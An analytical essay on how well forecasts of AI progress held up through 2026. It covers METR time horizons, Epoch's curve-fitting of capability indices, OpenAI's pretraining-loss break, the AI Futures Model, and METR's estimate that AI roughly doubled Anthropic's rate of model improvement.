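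Another forecast that proved too high came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had seen reasonable arguments for a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). This was a fast scenario, not a median. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and no system measured above eight hours until Opus 4.6, about six months later.

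GPT-5 also led some people to expect too little. In a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours that the *AI 2027* graph showed for the end of the year. The commenter called this strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve and did not see how a system eight times better could arrive in 2025. None did, but by April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, the best system had reached three hours, about seven times GPT-5's horizon.

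### Are benchmark horizons a guide to real work?

Naam's more basic objection is that benchmark results, even when forecast correctly, greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in a real workplace.

Naam estimates the task length at which AI agents succeed 80% of the time, using data on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give them. Naam then converts the same systems' ECI scores into the 80% horizons that METR's tests would be expected to show. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as the one estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

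Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but these compare the companies' internal results with the 26.7 hours extrapolated for the best system anywhere. They imply an 80% horizon on real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The lower ratios are fairer because they compare the same systems on two kinds of work.

We can roughly check the OpenAI figure using data from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. The first two rows below show how often agents finished a task without human intervention. We calculated the other two by drawing a METR-style curve through each pair of success rates, placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

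| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so Naam's method alone doesn't explain the low figure. The October result is still a rough estimate because it relies on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

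The measured growth depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts implied, and the table shows an increase of only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, with a doubling time of about five months. At that success rate, the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew at least as fast as the old benchmark trend of doubling every seven months, though from a lower level.

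The two horizons diverge because task length does not explain most of the failures. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate only from 46% to 35%. If long tasks are only slightly harder than short ones, agents must also fail at short ones quite often, and they succeed 80% of the time only on very short tasks.

Naam answers the objection that some of those failures may have been on impossible tasks, for example where the researcher's idea could never have worked. If 30% of the tasks in both groups were impossible, no agent could reach 80% overall. On the remaining tasks, the curve would give an 80% horizon of about 78 minutes instead of 16. That would be a big correction, but a 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of more than six hours, so impossible tasks would explain only part of the gap.

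Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A single horizon averages over these different jobs. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October. The table understates progress if researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they simply learned which tasks to hand over.

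Naam is right to criticize anyone who takes a 26-hour benchmark horizon to mean that an agent can be left alone with three working days' worth of tasks. But this criticism does not show that forecasters misjudged the benchmark itself. *AI 2027* was nearly right about METR's time horizon in 2025, and its weak point is assuming that the same horizon would carry over to research.

Whether OpenAI's own forecast came true similarly depends on definitions. In autumn 2025, the company set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that more than half of the successful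 tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI can fairly count its forecast as correct because its definition allowed for human direction, but someone who expected an intern that could work unsupervised for a day would count it as wrong.

### Small effects on the economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

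This was an easier forecast than the ones about benchmarks. National output and employment rarely change dramatically within 18 months for any reason, so predicting little change is usually safe. The forecast was also compatible with AI companies growing much faster than expected. Annual revenue of $100 billion is very large for two young companies but is only about a third of 1% of US output.

Software is a better test of whether new abilities lead to economic effects, because AI has changed so much of the work. In a September 2026 post, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalled that a year earlier many people had expected software output to explode, and engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies and teams have since basically reached that point. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and the benefits for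 users are unclear. Narayanan attributes this to the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which people still do and which would remain a bottleneck even if AI could do every task that someone can write down.

Forecasts that AI would damage the companies investing in it have a poor record. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, called Meta a dying company that had turned to AI because it did not know how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

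### What separates the hits from the misses

The most popular explanation is that forecasters underestimate AI on work that is easy to check and overestimate it on open-ended work. Mathematics fits this explanation well, because when a computer can verify a proof, a company can buy many more attempts and discard the failures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that the Navier–Stokes effort cost around $10 million. A forecaster who considered only how clever the next system would be could easily have missed how much a company might spend on one problem. Open-ended research also fits, since the people OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticised their agents' research judgment.

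But easy checking cannot be the whole explanation, because SWE-bench Verified is also marked automatically and progress on it was slower than expected. *AI 2027* overestimated that progress, as did forecasters in a separate survey, who predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. SWE-bench's high starting score may be part of the reason its progress fell short. The score was already 72% in early 2025, which left little room to exceed forecasts, while FrontierMath scores were still low and had much more room to rise.

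Todd thinks the low forecasts were too low because forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the older trend rises 6 points a year and the newer one 14. A forecaster who assumed the halfway rate of 10 points a year would be 6 points too low after 18 months, or about five months behind the faster trend.

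Splitting the difference was a sensible hedge, but it gave a forecast near 15 points, when the outcome would probably be near 21 if progress kept its new pace or near 9 if it fell back to the old one. A forecaster in that position needs a range wide enough to include both outcomes. Todd's ranges for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too narrow, and Todd also put too little weight on the possibility that progress would speed up again.

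### Which forecasts get counted

The conclusion drawn from a list of forecasting failures can depend on which forecasts were selected. Todd's article describes how almost everyone underestimated AI, while AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September 2026, it had settled five of the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and four had failed by expecting too much. These included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The only correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

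The predictions that get the most attention are usually bold, so many of them gave dates that were too early. Forecasting panels tend to err in the other direction, because organisers like to ask about new tests on which AI still scores badly. Scores on these tests have little room to fall, so a forecaster who is wrong by a lot will nearly always have guessed too low.

The two lists also differ in how they treat predictions that come true late. The ledger counts as a failure Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Narayanan observes that many teams have since reached nearly 100%, which suggests that Amodei was too early by a year or so. By Todd's rule of thumb, that is about normal for a company leader. An error of that size is serious for a company planning next quarter's hiring, but for a government writing a five-year plan, Amodei's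 forecast was much more useful than one that expected no change.

Many of the recent misses also share a cause. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all depend on general AI progress over the same 18 months. If that progress had slowed in 2025, the forecasts would probably all have been too high, so five wrong forecasts about this one fast period are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

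A longer history shows errors and revisions in both directions. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) describes claims made in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and again in late 2024, just before the period Todd examined, that progress had stalled. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved the date by which they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance from 2062 to 2076, while a new group surveyed in 2019 said 2060. The 16-year gap between two groups of experts surveyed at about the same time suggests that such dates are too unstable for a shift of a few years to mean much.

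Forecasters who have just underestimated AI may now overcorrect. Todd thinks a prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be an example. It could prove too high, although the outcome should still fall inside the stated range. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are updating too quickly on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. That evidence does not show that AI will soon match experts on tasks with no clear measure of success or in fields where progress depends on collecting new data, and these are the areas where forecasters have most often overestimated AI.

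## Has the rate of AI progress changed since 2024?

Many forecasts made in early 2025 were too low because forecasters did not know whether the faster progress of late 2024 would last. It did last, at least in mathematics and coding, and a single growth rate no longer describes AI progress since 2023. It is harder to tell whether the rate changed again in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster early that year, but the main capability indices show no change in trend at that point.

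### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a straight line still fitted the data on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a measure Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML, a test in which AI systems write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Taking the logarithm of the time horizon turns steady doubling into a straight line.

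Whether progress looks faster can depend on the scale. For its mathematics index, Epoch assumed that

chance of solving a problem = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. If a is 1, a system whose ability equals the difficulty solves the problem half the time. One more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. If ability rises in a straight line over time, the odds of solving a given problem multiply by the same factor every year. An acceleration means that this factor has grown.

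Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can change once, along with a jump in level |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | Can change once |
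| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a particular date |

A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually match past data better, even if it predicts badly. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to early results only, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured how well it predicted later ones. Epoch then repeated the test, adding one result at a time to the data used for fitting. The main score was a curve's typical error over the six months after the data used to fit it.

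In an invented example, an index starts at 100 and rises 1.5 points a quarter, reaching 107.5 at the sixth reading. Then reasoning models arrive. The next reading is 114, and the index gains 3.5 points a quarter from there, reaching 121 at the ninth reading. A single line fitted to all nine readings predicts 121.4 and 124.0 for the next two quarters. The true values are 124.5 and 128, so the typical error is 3.6 points. Two separate lines, one for the readings before reasoning models and one for those after, predict both values exactly.

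But the ninth reading could come out as 123 by luck. The line for reasoning models would then be too steep, because it rests on only three readings, and its typical error would be 3.2 points. The single line's error would fall to 2.6 points, so the wrong curve would have the smaller error.

To guard against this, Epoch checked whether leaving out any one release or any continuous tenth of the data would change the winner. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only systems that set a new record, or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held in all four.

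Separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers changed several things at once when they introduced reasoning models, so the test cannot show which change caused the acceleration.

The analysis also cannot show whether progress is still getting faster. Several of the other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Under the reasoning split, progress settles at a new constant rate, while under the hyperbolic curve it accelerates toward infinity. The two curves are hard to tell apart in data that stop in April 2026, but they give very different forecasts for 2028.

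### The speed-up where computers can check the answer

WeirdML was the exception, as a single line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained their systems for. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected.

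The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, in which the developer has a system attempt a problem many times, checks each attempt automatically, and adjusts the system to make successful attempts more likely. The developer gets far fewer useful training signals when the problem is to choose a promising research direction, because judging the choice might take a year and experts might disagree about the result.

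Ease of checking also affects which tests exist. As Naam points out, researchers who need to mark answers automatically will pick clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real jobs. Developers can train easily checked skills quickly, and those skills are also likely to have benchmarks. An index built from benchmarks could therefore show a general acceleration even if progress on much of the unmeasured work has sped up less.

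METR tried to cover some of that work in its November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old doubling time of seven months. AISI had already put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.2 months, so most of this speed-up is not new.

Results were weaker where the work needed judgment. AI systems failed to design useful evaluations for METR and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent work on designing evaluations, from systems such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

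That is progress, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. So we know that judgment lags behind coding, but not whether it is also improving more slowly.

### How solid is the time horizon trend?

METR's estimate of an individual system's time horizon is very uncertain once the system solves some of METR's hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the result for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

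METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only about one in six of its tasks lasting eight hours or more, and that the trend depended somewhat on its choice of tasks. Part of the difference between 4.2 and 3.6 months could therefore come from the new tasks in the November update.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons, though. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. Plausible errors could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by a little over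 four months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would cause such an error. Suppose a typical professional really takes one hour on METR's one-hour tasks but 16 hours on its eight-hour tasks. Growth from one-hour to eight-hour tasks, which METR records as three doublings, would then be four, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 2.7 months.

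The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold gain from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than a tenfold gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This is a poor explanation for the recent speed-up. The best systems already had horizons above 30 minutes before GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, so their later gains came on the harder part of the scale. If anything, the easier part made the older trend look faster than it was, and underlying ability accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

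### OpenAI's pretraining break

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of tests becoming too easy, because there is always more text to predict. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it.

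The loss falls as much in nine months at the new rate as it would in five years and four months at the old rate. By the usual measure of months ahead of trend, OpenAI would be more than four and a half years ahead, though much of that lead comes from how little the loss had fallen before.

The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR puts it at roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Separately, the researcher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz, who reports both points, thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

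Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into chunks for the model to predict. The tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 uses larger chunks, which are harder to predict, so without a correction the models after GPT-4 would look worse than they were. That might help explain why the curve was so flat before 2026, but not why it dropped afterwards.

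The choice of test text could matter more. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would predict OpenAI's software better without improving as much at everything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They compared the models by benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data.

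Evidence from downloadable models is somewhat reassuring. Ivanov got similar results on how capability relates to loss whether the loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of texts. We don't know whether this also holds for OpenAI's private data.

### Two years of research arriving at once

The commenter gw's explanation, that OpenAI was catching up after stalling on pretraining for two years, fits the public timeline. Around March 2026, OpenAI finished a base model nicknamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. Since outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months, OpenAI had time for one or more bigger runs on computing power it had not yet been able to use.

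By a rough calculation, catch-up could account for the entire break. Suppose that OpenAI's research produced improvements at a constant rate, that two years' worth went unused, and that all of them reached its models between February and November 2026. OpenAI would then have gained 33 months of progress in nine months, or 3.7 times the underlying rate. The observed fall in loss of 0.156 a year would imply an underlying rate of about 0.043 a year. If about half of the improvements from the period before the break went unused, the loss would have fallen by about 0.021 a year over that period, close to the measured 0.022.

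The match is partly luck, because the inputs are so approximate, but it shows that a sevenfold break could happen without OpenAI's researchers becoming any faster. If catch-up explains the break, loss should fall by about 0.04 a year once the backlog runs out, roughly a quarter of the current rate. If it is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, catch-up will no longer be a good explanation.

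In OpenAI's data, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released 14 months later. This also fits gw's account. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model, so OpenAI could already reach that loss by spending more. Release dates therefore depend on which sizes of model OpenAI chooses to build and sell, as well as on the progress of its research.

The main alternative is that AI has started to speed up pretraining research, in which case the faster rate should last or increase. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. But a forecast about next year is little evidence of what caused the break in February. The explanations are also compatible, since AI tools may have helped OpenAI work through its backlog.

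### Anthropic's curve bends less

If the break only reflected OpenAI catching up after a stall, a company that had not stalled should show no break. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, which allows a partial test. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

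This supports gw's explanation of why OpenAI's break was so large. It doesn't explain why the improvement in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up, since Anthropic had no obvious backlog. The two speedups are hard to compare because the companies measured loss on different texts.

The 2024 acceleration also did not occur at every company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous commenter, looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and because OpenAI then led the field, the overall frontier sped up too. Anthropic's rate did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

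The frontier as a whole did not speed up twice, and it is not advancing at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speedup should not simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI got a year earlier. Many people instead credit coding agents that help Anthropic's researchers. Nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because agents were not good enough then.

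This is a fair challenge, but two similar changes in slope can have different causes, and there are so few scores that "roughly double" could describe quite different speed-ups. The cause matters for forecasting because a company can adopt a method like reinforcement learning late only once, whereas help from AI should grow as the AI improves.

### Why the capability indices stayed straight

METR finds no break in early 2026 on either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI), although one would expect OpenAI's finished systems to start improving much faster if its base models suddenly did. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

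In Techkoll's summary, their idea is that a system's score depends both on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses extra output tokens, the text it produces while working on an answer. A system that uses more tokens well can score higher with almost no change in loss. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI while barely changing the loss.

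OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 would then have come mostly from better use of tokens, and its progress in 2026 more from better base models. Suppose the index rises 14 points a year throughout, and better base models supply 1.5 of those points before the break and seven times as many, or 10.5, after it. The contribution from everything else would then have to fall from 12.5 points a year to 3.5.

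That would be quite a coincidence if the two sources were independent. It would be less surprising if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other, or if developers returned to pretraining because reinforcement learning was yielding less. The relationship between loss and test scores may also not be linear, or the break may appear in the indices once they include more of the newer systems. The researchers call their account a possible explanation, and nothing published so far rules out the others.

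### Google DeepMind sees a steady rate

Google DeepMind's own figures look more like the indices than like OpenAI's loss curve. In October 2026, the company reported that using AI had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had been rising steadily, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company attributed that to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

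A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior executives, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called it a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both accounts could be accurate. An index can rise at a steady rate while AI contributes more, if other sources of progress contribute less. Suppose that human researchers once produced 12 points of improvement a year and now produce 8, because the easier ideas are gone, while AI adds 4. AI would be responsible for a third of the progress, but the growth rate would not have changed. A large contribution from AI therefore does not prove that progress has sped up. The accounts may also differ because the situation changed between October and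 the interview, or because executives have reasons to describe their products generously.

### How much can a few releases show?

Two years of results from reasoning models support both a jump in the level of AI capability and a change in the rate of progress in 2024. The data for 2026 are much thinner, and the choice of curve can predetermine the answer.

METR's fit to OpenAI's loss joins two straight segments at February 2026, so it cannot represent a jump. Suppose the loss had dropped once by 0.078 and then returned to its old pace, with new models three, six and nine months after the break. The second segment, which must start where the first ends, would still slope downwards at 0.156 a year. The only sign of the jump would be that the first model lay well below the segment and the last one above it.

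OpenAI's actual releases suggest several gains in a row more than a single jump. Mowshowitz dates the improvement from GPT-5.3 and describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, followed by a further gap to an unreleased model. Either a lasting change in the rate of progress or a backlog that took most of a year to clear would produce this pattern.

The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's internal capability index, which METR used in its assessment of the company. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with different trend lines. dprkay accepts METR's argument against a jump alone, but finds that a jump with Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. Reading the same points as a pure rate change instead would imply considerably faster progress in 2027.

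Observing releases over a longer period improves an estimate of the rate of progress more than observing more releases in the same period. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro was about 3.8 ECI points either side of the prediction. If every new system scatters around its trend by that much, six releases over six months determine the slope only to within 9 points a year, which is too wide to distinguish a rate of 14 from a rate of 20. Twelve releases in the same six months narrow the margin to 7 points. Six releases spread over a full year narrow it to 4.5, which is enough to distinguish the two rates most of the time. The true margins are wider than these, because successive systems from one company often share a base model and tend to be above or below the trend together.

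## Why did a model with AI-driven acceleration still miss the speed-up of 2026?

One remedy for a fixed growth rate is to let better AI speed up research within the model, so that the model calculates the growth rate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had built such a model. In November 2026, new evidence suggested how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Three months earlier, the group's forecasters had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance.

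The forecasters were right that AI would speed up AI research. But the size of the effect they predicted depended on several numbers they had chosen by judgment, and an error in one of those can distort a forecast as much as a wrong doubling time.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The original forecast described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's time horizons. The modellers extend the trend and guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's entire coding staff. They call such an AI an Automated Coder. They then work out how much effective compute it would take to build one. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a developer that doubles its training compute and finds methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

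Better methods come from experiments, and AI helps with these in two ways. AI that writes code lets researchers run experiments sooner. AI with good research taste, or skill at choosing directions and learning from results, gets more out of each experiment. In outline:

research effort = experiments run × value of each experiment

More research effort makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute. This leads to better AI, which in turn speeds up research. But ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more effort. Experiments also need computing power, so faster coding eventually leaves researchers waiting for chips.

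The next milestone after the Automated Coder is the superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete. The outcome then depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. In other simulations, the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power.

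### The numbers that people still choose

The AI Futures Project has data to support only some of the model's parameters and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". The modellers have to decide what level of ability makes an Automated Coder, how good AI's research taste is compared with its coding, how fast that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power limits research.

The last of these has a large effect on the speed-up. Suppose that AI makes researchers' labour ten times as productive, while the computing power for experiments stays the same. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use, with equal weight on labour and compute, research output rises by the square root of ten, or 3.2 times. But suppose that labour is a poorer substitute for compute:

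output = 1/(0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

The same tenfold gain now multiplies output by only 1.8, and no amount of labour could more than double it. No laboratory had seen a gain this large before 2026, so modellers had to choose a formula by extrapolating from much smaller changes.

The forecasters have also changed their minds about such settings. In December 2025, improvements to the model pushed back their median date for full coding automation by three to five years, in large part because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The size of that speed-up surprised them a year later.

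Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They cut their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, simply because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A simple version has three inputs, the present uplift u₀, the doubling time d, and the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide:

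uplift after t months = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part of the uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The starting value of 2 was a compromise. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. Anthropic's employees had estimated their uplift at 4 in an April survey. Starting from 4 would move the forecast for the Automated Coder eight months earlier, to September 2027.

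Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubted the employees' figure. The post judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast. It argued that if AI were that useful, forecasters should expect advanced AI much sooner.

The forecasters now had three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. They found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates. But the methods differ only in how they set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and they share the rest of the model. The similar dates were therefore weak evidence against an error in how the model turns better AI into faster research.

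A model in which AI contributes to AI research doesn't necessarily predict an early date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes this effect, but METR deliberately made the model conservative, for example by assuming that AI never takes over all of the work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The surprise came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

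METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence for the speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis, such as how to estimate the difficulty of test questions, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

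The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The index can't show what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, or about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. It thought other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for this.

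Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. As a result, outsiders can debate the index but not most of the case that AI caused the speed-up. Even the full evidence might not have settled that question, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August described the boost from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

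METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So when the AI Futures Project chose its inputs in August, Anthropic probably had better evidence about the speed-up than any outside forecaster.

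### How big was the miss?

Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. We can get the same figure by noting that progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, which added to the original 1 gives 1.7.

Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

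The miss looks even larger when measured as researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster software must improve for AI to double the overall rate of progress. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.) If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better software has to supply all the extra progress. Software must then improve three times as fast if it used to account for half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if it used to account for two-thirds.

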